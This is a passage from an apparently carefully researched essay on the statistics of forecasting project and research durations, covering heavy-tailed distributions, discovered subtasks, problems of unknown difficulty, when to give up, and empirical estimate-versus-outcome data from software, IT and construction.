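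The infinite mean comes entirely from values of *p* close to zero. If she is sure that *p* is at least 1%, the mean is 4.7 attempts, and if the minimum is one in a million, the mean is 13.8. A team that always stops after 99 attempts makes 5.2 attempts on average and gives up on 1% of its projects.

Language models provide a clean test because they can attempt a problem repeatedly with no memory of earlier attempts. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, examined records of Pythia models attempting 128 competition maths problems. On each problem, the failure rate fell exponentially with the number of attempts. The average failure rate across all the problems followed a power law, because a few problems with tiny success chances made up more and more of the remaining failures. Schaeffer and colleagues also proved that the exponent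 depends only on how many problems have success chances near zero. Unlike these models, people remember what they tried, so their chance of success may rise as they learn, or fall once they have used up their best ideas.

An attempt can also fail partway through and lose all its progress, as when a broken connection interrupts a file transfer. Suppose failures occur at random, every ten hours on average. A job that needs ten uninterrupted hours takes 17 hours on average, one that needs 20 takes 64, and one that needs 30 takes 191. *Asymptotic Behavior of Total Times For Jobs That Must Start Over* (Asmussen, Fiorini and colleagues, 2007) shows that the total time has an exponential tail if the job's uninterrupted length is fixed, but always has a heavy tail if that length is random with no upper limit. In this example, if the uninterrupted length is exponentially distributed with a mean of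 ten hours, the mean total time is infinite. As with an unknown *p*, the heavy tail comes from mixing easy cases with very hard ones. Saving progress at intervals removes most of the problem.

### Discovered subtasks

The essay *Task estimation* describes an experienced team that planned to rewrite a mature software product in six months and shipped it after two years, both in calendar time. The essay attributes part of the delay to "scope discovery", meaning that the team found some of the work only during the project.

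A simple model of discovery is that each completed task uncovers *r* others on average. One initial task leads to *r* more, those lead to *r*² more, and so on. For *r* below 1 the expected total is

1 + *r* + *r*² + … = 1/(1 − *r*).

If discovery alone had caused the fourfold overrun on the rewrite, *r* would have been 0.75. The mean is only part of the story, though. To get percentiles, the model needs a distribution for the number of tasks that each one uncovers. With the Poisson distribution, the usual choice for counts of independent events, the totals are:

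| *r* | Median | Mean | P90 | P99 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 1 task | 2 tasks | 4 tasks | 10 tasks |
| 0.8 | 2 tasks | 5 tasks | 11 tasks | 50 tasks |
| 0.9 | 2 tasks | 10 tasks | 21 tasks | 140 tasks |

At *r* = 0.9, the typical job contains two tasks, but one in a hundred contains 140 or more. A forecaster who has seen a few such jobs could easily believe they are all small.

This model is a branching process, a type of model that goes back to Francis Galton's nineteenth-century question about how family names die out. Corral and Font-Clos (2012), in *Criticality and self-organization in branching processes*, explain it with dominoes arranged as a tree, where each falling piece may topple others. Near *r* = 1, each generation of tasks is on average about as large as the last, so chance determines whether the list runs out quickly or lasts a long time. When *r* is exactly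 1, the list still runs out eventually, but its total length has a power-law tail with exponent 1/2 and therefore an infinite mean. *Critical and Near-Critical Branching Processes* describes how the distribution changes from nearly a power law to an exponential as *r* falls further below 1. If the number of new tasks each task creates follows a Poisson distribution, the power law holds up to roughly 190 tasks when *r* is 0.9 and roughly 20,000 when it is 0.99.

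When *r* exceeds 1, the list may never run out. At *r* = 1.1, the chance of that is 18%. This can represent an open-ended research problem in which each answer raises, on average, slightly more than one new question.

A similar threshold appears in the construction data. Vazquez and colleagues estimated the average number of successors that each late activity delays. In projects where that number was below one, fewer than 1% of activities slipped enough to move the end date. In projects where it was above one, the share ranged from almost nothing to about 15%. These activities were already in the schedule, so the data support the idea that delays spread but don't measure the discovery of new activities.

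The model's main weakness as a forecasting tool is its sensitivity to *r*. Mistaking an *r* of 0.9 for 0.8 halves the mean and cuts the P99 by almost two thirds. The model also assumes *r* is constant, but a team that gets to know its material will probably find fewer surprises towards the end.

### Multiplied factors

A duration tends towards a lognormal distribution if it equals a baseline multiplied by many independent factors, such as the state of the code, the quality of the data and the skill of the person. Its logarithm is then a sum of many independent terms, and such sums tend towards a normal distribution. The variances of the logarithms add, so five factors with a σ of 0.42 each would produce the researcher's σ of 0.94.

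*Task estimation* gives a different explanation for the same curve. A developer may need several attempts at a problem, and then more after code review, so the work resembles a loop with a random number of passes. According to the essay, this can quickly generate a lognormal. A reader objected that a loop only adds up times, which would give a normal distribution, and argued that a lognormal requires loops inside loops, with stages such as solving the problem, checking with management and checking with clients.

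The essay's claim fails for the simplest loop, in which each pass has the same chance of being the last. Asmussen and colleagues use the standard result that the total time for such a loop has an exponential tail, provided that the single passes don't have heavy tails. If the pass times are exponentially distributed, the total is exactly exponential. Its P99 is 6.6 times its median, against 10.2 times for a lognormal with σ = 1, and the gap widens at higher percentiles. The reader's normal curve is wrong for this loop too, since a normal curve requires a large and nearly fixed number of passes. If the pass times are lognormal, the total can have a lognormal tail, but that doesn't explain why the pass times are lognormal.

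Nested loops explain a lognormal distribution only if each loop keeps the same number of passes every time it starts, a condition that neither the essay nor the reader mentions. With four nested loops that each average two passes, the innermost step runs 16 times on average. If every inner loop draws a new number of passes each time it starts, the high and low draws average out. The number of innermost steps then has the same kind of distribution as a single loop, with a standard deviation of about 15 and an exponential tail. If each loop instead draws its number once and keeps it throughout the project, as when a difficult client stays difficult at every meeting, the four numbers multiply. The mean is still 16, but the standard deviation is 32, and adding more loops brings the distribution closer to a lognormal.

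Huberman and Wilkinson's *Performance Variability and Project Dynamics* also derives a lognormal distribution, but from a different model. Tasks run in parallel and cause rework on one another, and each week a matrix of random numbers multiplies the work remaining. Their example is a software client with an interface, a database front end and a networking layer. After one week, 90%, 97% and 84% of the work remains, because rework from strong dependencies cancels most of the progress. In the second week, the interface's remaining work rises to 94% while that of the other two parts falls. Finishing times are normally distributed around the average when fluctuations are small, but become lognormal above a threshold, with some projects taking far longer than average. Modular designs, in which fewer tasks affect one another, reduce both the average finishing time and the fluctuations.

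This model supports the idea that rework widens the distribution, but it is only theoretical. With a single task, the logarithm of the remaining work is a random walk that drifts downwards. The time such a walk takes to reach a fixed level has an eventually exponential tail, which is thinner than a lognormal's. The lognormal therefore probably describes most of the range but exaggerates the chance of extreme delays.

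### Choosing the order of research steps

So far this section has treated the arrangement of subtasks as fixed, but researchers can often choose the order. *Research as a Stochastic Decision Process* (Steinhardt, 2018) proposes a method for choosing it in projects where every step must succeed, and Steinhardt credits the method with part of a large rise in his own output. He recommends starting with whichever step yields the most information per unit of time. If researchers do the easy steps first and a hard step then fails, the earlier work is mostly wasted. Starting with the hardest step isn't always right either, because people call a step "hard" both when it is likely to fail and when it merely takes long.

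His example has an easy step with a 90% chance of success that takes 30 minutes, and a hard step with a 40% chance that takes four hours. If a failure shows only at the end of a step, starting with the easy step saves 240 minutes in the 10% of cases where it fails, or 24 minutes on average. Starting with the hard step saves 30 minutes in the 60% of cases where it fails, or 18 minutes on average, so the easy step should go first.

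Now assume that failure can strike at any moment during a step, at a constant rate λ. A step that takes time *T* and succeeds with probability *p* has

λ = −ln(*p*)/*T*,

which is 0.21 per hour for the easy step and 0.23 for the hard one. The step with the higher rate should go first, so the answer reverses.

| When a failure shows | Expected time, easy step first | Expected time, hard step first |
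| --- | --- | --- |
| Only at the end of the step | 246 minutes | 252 minutes |
| At a constant rate during the step | 169.9 minutes | 168.5 minutes |

In this example, choosing the best order saves six minutes at most, while noticing failures early saves more than an hour on average. The order can matter much more when steps differ more in length and chance of success. For example, a two-hour step with a 65% chance of success should clearly come before a twelve-hour step with a 90% chance.

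Steinhardt prefers the constant-rate version partly because it extends easily to many steps. The other version does too, although he thought it required comparing every possible order. Swapping two neighbouring steps shows that the one with the larger (1 − *p*)/*T* should go first, so sorting the steps by that ratio gives the best order. For his two steps, the ratios are 0.20 and 0.15 per hour, which again puts the easy step first.

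He says that both assumptions are probably somewhat wrong. Ord (2025) gives some evidence for constant failure rates in AI agents working on research-engineering tasks. Their success on longer tasks fits a model in which they have a constant chance of failing in each minute that a human would need for the task, and failing any subtask means failing the whole. Under this model, an agent that succeeds half the time on one-hour tasks would succeed a quarter of the time on two-hour tasks. Ord leaves open whether the model holds for other sets of tasks. The model also describes when failures occur, while the method depends on when somebody notices them, and an agent can carry on for hours after a fatal mistake.

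Testing feasibility before executing anything brings bigger gains. A researcher can look at a few thousand downloaded examples before setting up a large dataset and training a model on it. She can run a simulation to see whether a theorem is true before trying to prove it. If a component of a system is difficult to build, she can substitute a version that cheats, for instance by using the test answers, to find out how well the whole system could perform at best. In the two-step example, a 30-minute test that settled whether the hard step was feasible would cut the expected time from 246 minutes to 128.

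None of this shortens a project in which every step succeeds. When failures show only at the end, such a project takes 270 minutes in either order, and the test would add 30 minutes. The method saves time on failed projects, so a group that adopts it should expect to finish more projects per year, even though each successful one may take as long as before. A forecaster who looks only at how long completed projects took would miss this improvement.

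When a research step fails, there is usually another way to try it. Steinhardt pictures these options as a branching search tree. A project with three steps and ten ways to do each has 1,000 combinations, but only 30 options to try if the researcher can test each step separately. If one combination works and every trial takes a day, finding it would take about 17 days on average by testing steps separately and about 500 by testing whole combinations. In Steinhardt's experience, steps usually depend on each other, so an experiment gives no signal until several parts are right at once.

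His answer is to rule out whole branches. One failed trial eliminates 0.1% of the tree, but showing that a particular first step can never work eliminates 10%. So after every failure he asks whether its cause would also defeat similar attempts. He once spent months on approaches that were all failing for the same reason, although he had the data to see this within a couple of weeks. In forecasting terms, he had treated strongly correlated attempts as independent.

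### When to break a project down

Splitting a project into tasks should help a forecast when the list is nearly complete and the tasks resemble work whose durations are on record. Errors in the task estimates then partly cancel, and the forecaster can see which task adds the most uncertainty. In practice, splitting can also make the forecast worse. Bernhardsson wrote that for projects longer than a few weeks, adding up subproject estimates had been far less accurate for him than a gut feeling based on how nervous he was about unexpected risks.

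That is one person's impression, but the arithmetic shows how it could happen. If ten independent tasks each have a median of one week and a σ of 1, their medians add up to ten weeks, but the mean total is 16.5 weeks and the P90 is about 25. If the tasks are perfectly correlated, the P90 rises to 36 weeks. If every task, including the newly discovered ones, uncovers half a new task on average, the mean doubles to 33 weeks. A more detailed list makes the forecast look more precise, but it doesn't account for correlation between tasks or add the missing ones.

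A commenter on *Task estimation* compared estimates with outcomes for whole projects and found a P10 of one times the estimate, a median of twice and a P90 of four times. This range is narrower than the essay's range for single tasks, as expected for a sum. But adding up tasks with σ = 1 can't explain a median of twice the estimate, because the median of the sum approaches its mean as the list gets longer, and the mean is only 1.65 times the sum of the estimates. Undiscovered work could explain the rest, although the commenter shared no data and may have studied projects whose estimates weren't sums of tasks.

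A column in Communications of the ACM describes programmers who report that they are 90% complete, and sincerely report the same a week later. It calls the cause "second order ignorance", the things that developers don't know they don't know. According to the column, progress slows towards the end, so a product that is 90% complete has used only about half of its total time. Discovering new tasks during the work has the same effect. If each completed task reveals 0.9 new ones on average (*r* = 0.9), a developer with one known task left has an average of ten to go.

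A planner can allow for missing tasks by estimating *r* from earlier projects. If a team listed 40 tasks at the start of its last project and had completed 100 by the end, *r* was 0.6, and a new list of 30 should grow to about 75. Such estimates are probably too low, because the projects that uncovered the most work are the least likely to have finished.

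## Problems whose difficulty is unknown to within a factor of ten

For some problems, nobody can write a task list or estimate how fast it will grow, because nobody knows what a solution would involve. *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* (Owen Cotton-Barratt, 2014) gives four examples: building an economical fusion reactor, settling the Goldbach conjecture, producing a machine superintelligence, and writing down a concrete description of human values. It contrasts them with giving every child a laptop, which is hard but has a cost that people could estimate fairly well.

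In his model, every problem has a threshold, *D*. Spending *D* units of work solves the problem completely, and spending less achieves nothing. If the units are researcher-years, *D* is working time, so a calendar forecast also requires knowing the team's size. *D* is fixed but unknown, so the forecast is a probability distribution over its possible values.

Cotton-Barratt's rough test for this kind of ignorance is that no range from *X* to 10*X* should contain more than 30% of the probability. The researcher's forecast for her six-week project is far from meeting this test. Her lognormal puts 78% of the probability between 1.9 and 19 weeks, and σ would have to rise from 0.94 to about 3 to bring that down to 30%.

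### A prior with no scale

If a forecaster knows nothing about the size of a problem, her conclusions shouldn't depend on whether she counts in days or years. Only a power law keeps its shape under such a change of units, so Cotton-Barratt starts from a power-law prior. Once *z* units of work have failed to solve the problem, she can rule out every difficulty *D* below *z*, which leaves a Pareto distribution with its minimum at *z*.

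Suppose the probability that a problem takes more than *z* units of work is proportional to *z*^(−α). After *z* units have failed, the chance that the next unit succeeds is roughly α/*z*. The chance of success before the total work doubles is 1 − 2^(−α), however much work has already failed.

Cotton-Barratt takes this proposal from *Predicting AGI* (Fallenstein and Mennen, 2013). They applied it to the time until researchers have a clear idea of how much more progress artificial general intelligence needs, rather than to the time until it arrives.

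The argument from ignorance doesn't determine α. In *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, Sevilla and Erdil (2022) get α = 1 only by also assuming that successes arrive at a constant hazard rate λ, which the forecaster doesn't know.

1. A prior for λ that doesn't depend on the unit of time has a density ∝ 1/λ.
2. After a time *T* with no success, the density becomes ∝ exp(−λ*T*)/λ. This has infinite weight near λ = 0, and taken literally it implies that success will never come.
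3. Sevilla and Erdil therefore add one "virtual success", which multiplies the density by λ and leaves *T* · exp(−λ*T*).
4. Averaging exp(−λ*t*), the chance of no success during a further time *t*, over this density gives *T*/(*T* + *t*).

The result is a Pareto distribution for the total time, with α = 1, which is the continuous version of the 1/(*n* + 1) rule for repeated attempts with an unknown chance of success. A team that has worked for ten researcher-years without success would have a 50% chance of succeeding in the next ten. Assuming half a virtual success instead of one would lower α to 0.5 and the chance to 29%. Sevilla and Erdil warn that their rule does particularly badly when there is reason to expect a long wait and the observation period has been short. Both conditions hold in most young research fields.

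### Equal chances for every doubling

Cotton-Barratt's second prior replaces α with two bounds. The forecaster names *x*, the least work that could plausibly solve the problem, and *y*, the most. She then spreads the probability evenly over the logarithm of *D* between them, which makes *D* log-uniform:

P(*D* < *z*) = ln(*z*/*x*) / ln(*y*/*x*).

He offers this as a crude approximation to a smooth, wide curve. In the example he draws, the approximation stays within about a factor of two of the curve over the central range.

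Suppose *D* lies between 1 and 1,000 researcher-years and is spread evenly on a log scale. Each factor of ten then has a one-third chance of containing *D*, slightly above the 30% limit, though Cotton-Barratt lets users adjust that figure. The chance that *D* lies between 10 and 20 is ln 2/ln 1,000, or 10%, and every other doubling within the range has the same chance. So if a field doubles its cumulative work every two years, each two-year period within the range is equally likely, judged at the outset, to produce the solution.

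Now suppose the first ten researcher-years fail. The forecaster removes every outcome below 10 and rescales the rest, so the chance of success in the next ten rises to ln 2/ln 100, or 15%. Her median for the total work also rises, from 32 researcher-years to 100, and her mean from 145 to 215. Doubling the work to 20 researcher-years is more likely to bring success than a doubling was at the outset, but the failure has ruled out the easy outcomes that kept the median low.

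The 15% depends heavily on the upper bound, *y*. It would be 30% if *y* were 100, and 10% if *y* were 10,000. Cotton-Barratt thinks people may find such a bound easier to judge than α. That seems right, but they would still have to estimate how hard an unsolved problem could be at most.

A Pareto distribution with α = 0.22 gives about the same chance of success in the eleventh researcher-year as the log-uniform distribution, about 2%. But the Pareto has an infinite mean and gives a 37% chance that *D* exceeds 1,000, which the log-uniform rules out. We can't tell from the work done so far which fits better.

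### If the problem may have no solution

Both priors assume that enough work will eventually succeed. To drop that assumption, let *q* be the initial chance that the problem is insoluble, and let *G* be the chance that a soluble problem would still be unsolved by now. By Bayes' rule, the updated chance of insolubility is

*q* / (*q* + (1 − *q*)*G*).

After ten failed researcher-years, *G* is two thirds, because those years cover one of the three factors of ten. If *q* is 20%, the chance that the problem is insoluble rises to 0.2/(0.2 + 0.8 × 2/3), or 27%. This lowers the chance of success in the next ten researcher-years from 15% to 0.73 × 15%, or 11%.

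| Work done without success | Chance that the problem is insoluble | Chance that the next doubling succeeds, if soluble | Chance that it succeeds overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 researcher-year | 20% | 10% | 8% |
| 10 researcher-years | 27% | 15% | 11% |
| 100 researcher-years | 43% | 30% | 17% |
| 500 researcher-years | 71% | 100% | 29% |

A doubling takes far more work in the later rows than in the earlier ones. The chance that one more researcher-year succeeds falls with each row, from 8% for the second researcher-year to 0.06% for the thousandth.

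Insolubility has an even larger effect on the usual summary figures. The mean is infinite for any *q* above zero. The initial median rises from 32 researcher-years to 75, and after ten researcher-years without a solution it is 237 instead of 100. After about 178 researcher-years without a solution, the problem is more likely than not to be insoluble, and there is no finite median. A forecaster can then still give the chance of a solution by some date, but any "typical" duration applies only if the problem is soluble.

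### How elapsed time changes the forecast

An outsider often knows only how long a project has been running. How much longer she should expect it to take depends on the distribution of possible durations. All three curves below match the researcher's median and P90. The first figure in each cell is the chance of finishing in the next week, and the second is the expected remaining time.

| Unfinished after | Exponential | Lognormal, σ = 0.94 | Pareto, α = 1.34 |
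| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 weeks | 11%, 8.7 weeks | 13%, 9.4 weeks | 19%, 18 weeks |
| 20 weeks | 11%, 8.7 weeks | 9%, 14 weeks | 6%, 59 weeks |
| 60 weeks | 11%, 8.7 weeks | 5%, 26 weeks | 2%, 178 weeks |

An exponential distribution has a constant hazard, so a project that is a year late has the same expected remaining time as a new one. The lognormal's hazard falls after an early peak because a project that is still running is probably one of the long ones. Under the lognormal, a project's expected remaining time dips slightly during the first two weeks and then grows.

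Under the Pareto distribution, the expected remaining time is proportional to the time already spent. In Cook's example, with α = 2, a project at the one-year mark is expected to take another year. If it is still unfinished after that year, it is expected to take two more, an estimate he thinks nobody would believe. The estimate is surprising partly because it is a mean. At week 20, the researcher's Pareto has a median remaining time of only about 14 weeks, but a few very long durations raise the mean to 59.

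Each month without success may be evidence that the monthly chance of success was low from the start, even if the work is not getting harder. The same is true of repeated attempts whose chance of success is unknown.

### When to give up

If a late project's prospects keep getting worse, a team might do better to start something else. In *σ-driven project management*, Bernhardsson (2022) calculates when the team should switch. He assumes that durations follow a lognormal distribution with its median at the original estimate, that every finished project is worth the same, and that another project, nearly as promising, is available. He also assumes that the team learns nothing until the project suddenly finishes and can abandon it at any moment.

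The team should then compare the hazard of the current project with what a new one offers. The dates in his table are close to when the hazard drops below the highest value of *F*(*t*)/*t* for a new project, where *F*(*t*) is the chance of finishing by time *t*. This ratio undervalues a new project because it counts the whole of *t* even if the project finishes early and frees the team for other work.

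A team that always moves straight on to another project of the same kind, and gives up on each at time *c*, will finish

*F*(*c*) / (mean time spent per project)

projects per unit of time. Choosing *c* to maximise this gives much earlier dates. Percentages in the "give up" columns are of the original estimate.

| σ | Bernhardsson: give up at | Share finished | Maximum output: give up at | Share finished | Extra output compared with never giving up |
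| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.8 | 674% | 99% | 325% | 93% | 2% |
| 1.0 | 320% | 88% | 173% | 71% | 12% |
| 1.2 | 153% | 64% | 94% | 48% | 40% |
| 1.4 | 72% | 41% | 49% | 31% | 96% |

A team that follows Bernhardsson's dates loses under 3% of the maximum output, so the exact date does not matter much. His main conclusion, that a team should abandon more projects when the work is more uncertain, still holds. Giving up hardly helps at σ = 0.8 but nearly doubles output at σ = 1.4. However, few teams know their σ well enough to tell 1.0 from 1.4, and between those values the best date to give up moves from well after the estimate to well before it.

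How quickly a team can find replacement projects matters at least as much. Tsetlin, McCardle and Winkler advise basing the decision on two rates: how quickly new projects turn up and how quickly the team usually succeeds. A team that finds new projects faster can spend less time on an unresolved one. In the example with σ = 1, if finding each new project takes half the original estimate, the best time to give up moves later, from 173% of the estimate to about 370%.

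For a problem that has no substitute, the advice can reverse. *Never-ending Search for Innovation* (Benkert and Letina, 2024) models a search through many possible approaches, at most one of which works. Suppose there is an 80% chance that one does, and the team has tried a third of them without success. The chance that one of the rest works is now 73%, as in the insolubility example. But the chance that the working approach is in any given untried tenth of the original list has risen from 8% to 11%.

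That rise is enough to keep the search going. Suppose the team plans to stop after one last batch, which includes every approach worth its cost. The next approach on the list is just short of worthwhile. When the batch fails, that approach becomes more likely to work, and so becomes worth trying. Benkert and Letina prove that a rational team that starts such a search never stops until it succeeds, so it may search forever. The search does slow down, because they assume that the cost of later approaches rises without limit.

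They warn outsiders against shutting down research that seems to have gone on too long. Their result holds only if the team can reduce its effort to almost nothing and gains nothing by stopping. Bernhardsson's team gains a new project by stopping, so the two arguments don't conflict. His argument is a better fit for a laboratory choosing among fifty possible papers, while theirs better fits a field with one problem it can't avoid.

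A team can also abandon an approach but keep working on the problem. Wu (2026), in *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty*, studies the case where failure may mean either that the approach is wrong or that the problem is so hard that even a right approach takes a long time. For example, suppose each approach has an even chance of being right, and the problem is equally likely to be easy or hard. A right approach takes one month on average if the problem is easy and ten if it is hard.

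If a team works on one approach for two months without success, the chance that the approach is right falls from 50% to 32%. If the team then fails for two months on a second approach, the chance that the first is right rises to 36%. The second failure makes it more likely that the problem is hard, and two months is too short to test an approach to a hard problem.

Wu shows that if the team knew how hard the problem was, it should give each approach a fixed amount of work and never return to it. When the team doesn't know, the best policy is to alternate between trying new approaches and returning to abandoned ones, doing more and more work on each existing approach before looking for another. If "hard" means impossible, the team eventually stops looking for new approaches. So a forecaster who sees researchers return to an old idea shouldn't assume that they have run out of better ones.

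### What the models leave out

The case for the Pareto distribution is theoretical. When a reader asked Cook whether he had any reason to think that projects follow it, another reader replied that it is qualitatively reasonable for open-ended work, where nothing prevents a six-month job from taking years. This supports a heavy tail, but not specifically a power law. Cotton-Barratt suggests estimating α from a very broad class of solved problems, but does not do so. In one relevant dataset, Bergal's *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, the times to resolution fit an exponential distribution instead. There is no standard value of α, so for now it is best to try a range of values.

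The threshold is also unrealistic, since half-finished research is often useful. Cotton-Barratt gives a partial answer in a follow-up essay about whole fields. He imagines 100 equally valuable problems, each 5% harder than the one before, with researchers dividing their effort equally among those still unsolved. After 200 units of work they have solved 16, after 1,000 they have solved 58, and after 2,000 they have solved 81. Each problem yields nothing until it is solved, but the field as a whole makes steady progress with diminishing returns. The answer fails if one result is worth far more than the others, and in that case he recommends returning to the single-problem model.

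Researchers usually know more about a problem than how long they have failed to solve it. Under either prior, a solution could arrive at any moment, but nobody thinks that spending another $100 on fusion today will finish the job today. Cotton-Barratt accepts this and argues that it matters little for deciding whether to fund a problem, because that decision depends on the long-run effect of extra work, but it matters a great deal for forecasting the next month. Cook likewise says that anyone who knows which parts of a project are complete should use that information. Such progress can mislead, however. Solving nine parts out of ten is good evidence that a project is nearly finished only if the parts are similar, since the one remaining part may contain nearly all the difficulty.

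Finally, some problems have a known slow solution. Cotton-Barratt notes that the distribution then spreads out as before up to the amount of work the slow solution requires, and has a spike there. In the log-uniform example after ten failed researcher-years, adding a method certain to solve the problem by a total of 200 researcher-years lowers the expected total from 215 to 111 and the chance of insolubility to zero. The slow method has a 35% chance of being needed. Asking whether such a method exists may improve the forecast more than any refinement of the curve.

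## Records of estimated and actual times

The largest public records that compare estimates with outcomes come from software, corporate IT and construction. None of the datasets in this section covers alignment research or AI training, so any conclusion drawn from them about such work is an inference. They can still help check whether estimates tend to fall at the median outcome, and whether the spread of outcomes around the estimates looks lognormal and keeps the same σ as jobs get bigger.

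### Software tasks

Bernhardsson tested his lognormal model on a set of software tasks he found online. The median overrun ratio was exactly 1 and the mean was 1.81. His fitted curve, a Student's t on the logarithms of the ratios, has a P99 of 32 times the estimate. A lognormal with the same median and mean would have a σ of 1.09 and a P99 of about 13. His histogram omits tasks estimated at seven hours or less, because they skewed the analysis and there was an odd spike at exactly seven.

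The tasks came from Software in Partnership (SiP), a company that built back-office systems for insurers. Jones and Cullum (2019) describe its records in *A conversation around the analysis of the SiP effort estimation dataset*. Between February 2004 and December 2014, 22 developers estimated 10,266 tasks in working hours, and about 86% of the tasks involved only one developer. Developers had to account for seven hours every day and many estimates were for one whole day, which explains the spike at seven hours. When the company extracted the data, 1,848 tasks were still unfinished and it had cancelled another 166.

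If Bernhardsson used the public copy of his code, *software estimation*, his median and mean also leave out the shorter tasks. The code fixes the centre of the fitted curve at a ratio of 1, so the fitted median is an assumption, although the raw median was also 1. It treats the hours spent so far on unfinished tasks as final, which makes some ratios too low. It also counts a task once for each developer who worked on it. Cullum, who ran the company, recalls that when a task was spiralling out of control, a developer not included in the estimate would join. The code therefore probably counts some of the worst overruns twice. Jones made the same mistake in an early version of one of his analyses.

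*The CESAW dataset* (Jones and Nichols, 2021) describes a second, larger public dataset of 61,817 tasks from 45 software projects, five of them safety-critical, with start times, end times and interruptions. CESAW is roughly a tenth of a collection that the Software Excellence Alliance released in spring 2026, which has 679,904 tasks from 1,211 projects (Jones, 2026, *Detailed management data on 1,211 software projects*).

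In a 2022 post on the same blog, Jones analyzed the 8,252 SiP tasks left after excluding unfinished and cancelled ones. Of these, 33% took less time than estimated, 37% took exactly the estimated time and 30% took longer. Because of the exact matches, the median ratio of actual to estimated time is 1, and it would stay at 1 even if the other errors leaned moderately in one direction. A lognormal distribution would not have this spike at 1. Rounding probably explains many of the matches, because developers entered their hours from memory at the end of the day.

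In the early years, the SiP developers gave clients estimates that left little room for trouble. After some angry reactions to late work, they generally added a tolerance of 5–20%. So a median of 1 doesn't show that developers naturally guess the median, as Bernhardsson suspected they do.

Jones also calculated that about two thirds of tasks should take between 0.46 and 2.0 times their estimate in SiP, and between 0.29 and 2.4 times in CESAW. For a lognormal distribution, those ranges correspond to σ values of about 0.73 and 1.06.

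The essay *Task estimation* bases its σ of 1 on data from another company, which it doesn't name. Developers there tracked their working time to within about five minutes and signed out of tasks to attend meetings. According to the essay, tasks estimated at 2, 5 and 13 hours all had the same distribution of overrun ratios, with a mean of about 1.6. That mean agrees with a σ of 1. Outsiders can't check the fit, because the data are proprietary, the published charts are illustrations, and the essay doesn't report the number of tasks or a test against other curves.

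The factor of 1.6 persisted even when the developers tried to correct for it. If they had raised their estimates by 60% and worked as before, the mean ratio would have dropped to 1. Either they corrected much less than they thought, or the work expanded to fill the extra time.

### IT projects

Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2022), in *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns*, argue that cost overruns on whole projects have power-law tails. They collected 5,392 IT projects completed between 2002 and 2014, about half from companies and half from US federal agencies. For the 4,677 projects with both an estimated and an actual cost, the ratio of actual to estimated cost had a median of 1.0 and a mean of 1.8. These figures are almost the same as for Bernhardsson's tasks, though his ratios compare times, not costs. The worst overrun was on a small workflow project that had a budget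 of $1,500 and cost $425,000. Only 29 of the 367 companies they approached agreed to share data.

They fitted a power law to the upper tail of each kind of overrun. Their exponents are for the probability density, so the exponents for the probability of exceeding a given overrun are one lower.

| Overrun in | Projects | Tail starts at | Density exponent | Tail exponent | Mean | Variance | Expected final ratio for a project already at twice its estimate |
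| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cost | 4,677 | 2.00 times the estimate | 2.3 | 1.3 | Finite | Infinite | 8.7 |
| Effort (working time) | 158 | 1.49 times | 2.6 | 1.6 | Finite | Infinite | 5.3 |
| Schedule (calendar time) | 962 | 1.08 times | 3.3 | 2.3 | Finite | Finite | 3.5 |

The last column uses the formula α*t*₀/(α − 1) for unfinished work under a power law. If a project has already taken twice its planned duration, using the cost exponent to forecast its release date would give an expected total of nearly nine times the plan, instead of three and a half times.

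The evidence for a power law is also strongest for cost. Flyvbjerg and colleagues compared a power law with a lognormal over all the cost overruns, and the power law fitted clearly better. For effort and schedule, they describe only a test that failed to reject the power law, and a lognormal might have passed that test too.

### Construction activities

Vazquez, Marasinou and colleagues (2023), in *Activity delay patterns in project networks*, found a lognormal distribution instead. They had data on 320,510 finished activities from 180 construction schedules, and studied the third of those activities that took more than two days longer than planned. They fitted the distribution to the days of delay, so it excludes activities that finished early or on time.

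The raw delays didn't follow a lognormal distribution. They came closer as the researchers adjusted for each activity's planned duration, the number of other activities linked to it, and the words in its name. For example, "excavation" was associated with longer delays and "check" with shorter ones. After all the adjustments, a standard test could no longer distinguish the remaining variation from a lognormal, even with more than 100,000 delays. But σ fell only from 1.32 to 1.15, so even a planner who knew all these factors could predict little about how late a late activity would be.

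In a follow-up, Vazquez (2023), in *Emerge of scaling in project schedules*, used 118 schedules of at least 1,000 activities to work out how such delays affect a whole project. He calculated the project delays from a model and didn't compare them with observed ones. The model treats the project's delay as roughly the largest delay among its activities. For a typical schedule, the result grows as

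*N*^0.2 · *d*^0.7,

where *N* is the number of activities and *d* is the longest planned duration of any single activity. Ten times as many activities would make the delay about 60% longer, and so would doubling the longest activity.

The model's absolute figures are hard to believe. It gives one project a 95% chance of finishing more than 42 years late, and another the same chance of finishing more than 13 years late. By contrast, Vazquez and colleagues cite earlier research in which construction projects had a median delay of 20–40% of their duration, depending on sector.

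The problem seems to be that the lognormal describes most of the 100,000 delays quite well but is useless for the worst few, in its extreme tail. The follow-up uses a simpler version of the model, which adjusts only for planned duration. In that version, a late activity planned to take ten days has a median delay of 87 days, and one such activity in a thousand is almost ten years late. A schedule with thousands of activities could easily include one of these, but in practice someone would step in long before the delay reached ten years.

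Vazquez also derives a power-law tail for project delays from lognormal delays to activities. This step looks mistaken because the chance that the largest delay exceeds some level is at most the sum of the chances for each activity. For a fixed number of activities, the largest delay therefore can't have a heavier tail than a lognormal.

### Why the fitted curves disagree

The results disagree partly because the researchers measured different things. The construction curve shows how late the delayed activities were, while the IT curves show the final ratio for whole projects, so both could be right.

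The ratio of actual to estimated figures also depends on which estimate is used. Flyvbjerg and colleagues measured cost against the final business case, usually a "most likely" figure with up to 15% for contingencies. The commenter on *Task estimation* who reported projects with a median of twice the estimate may have used a much earlier guess. If a team resets its estimate after each delay, a project that took three times its first estimate can be recorded as on schedule.

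Another difficulty is that few cases reach the tail. Flyvbjerg and colleagues mention a 2006 study by Little, who followed 106 software projects at one company and concluded that their schedule ratios were lognormal, with a mean of 2. A sample that small can hardly distinguish a lognormal from a Pareto. If both curves are matched to the researcher's six and twenty weeks, the expected number of projects out of 106 that exceed ten times the median is 0.8 under the lognormal and 2.4 under the Pareto, so observing one or two would not show which curve is right. Among 962 projects, the size of the IT schedule dataset, the expected numbers are 7 and 22. If the real curves differ by about that much, a direct comparison on those data might settle the question.

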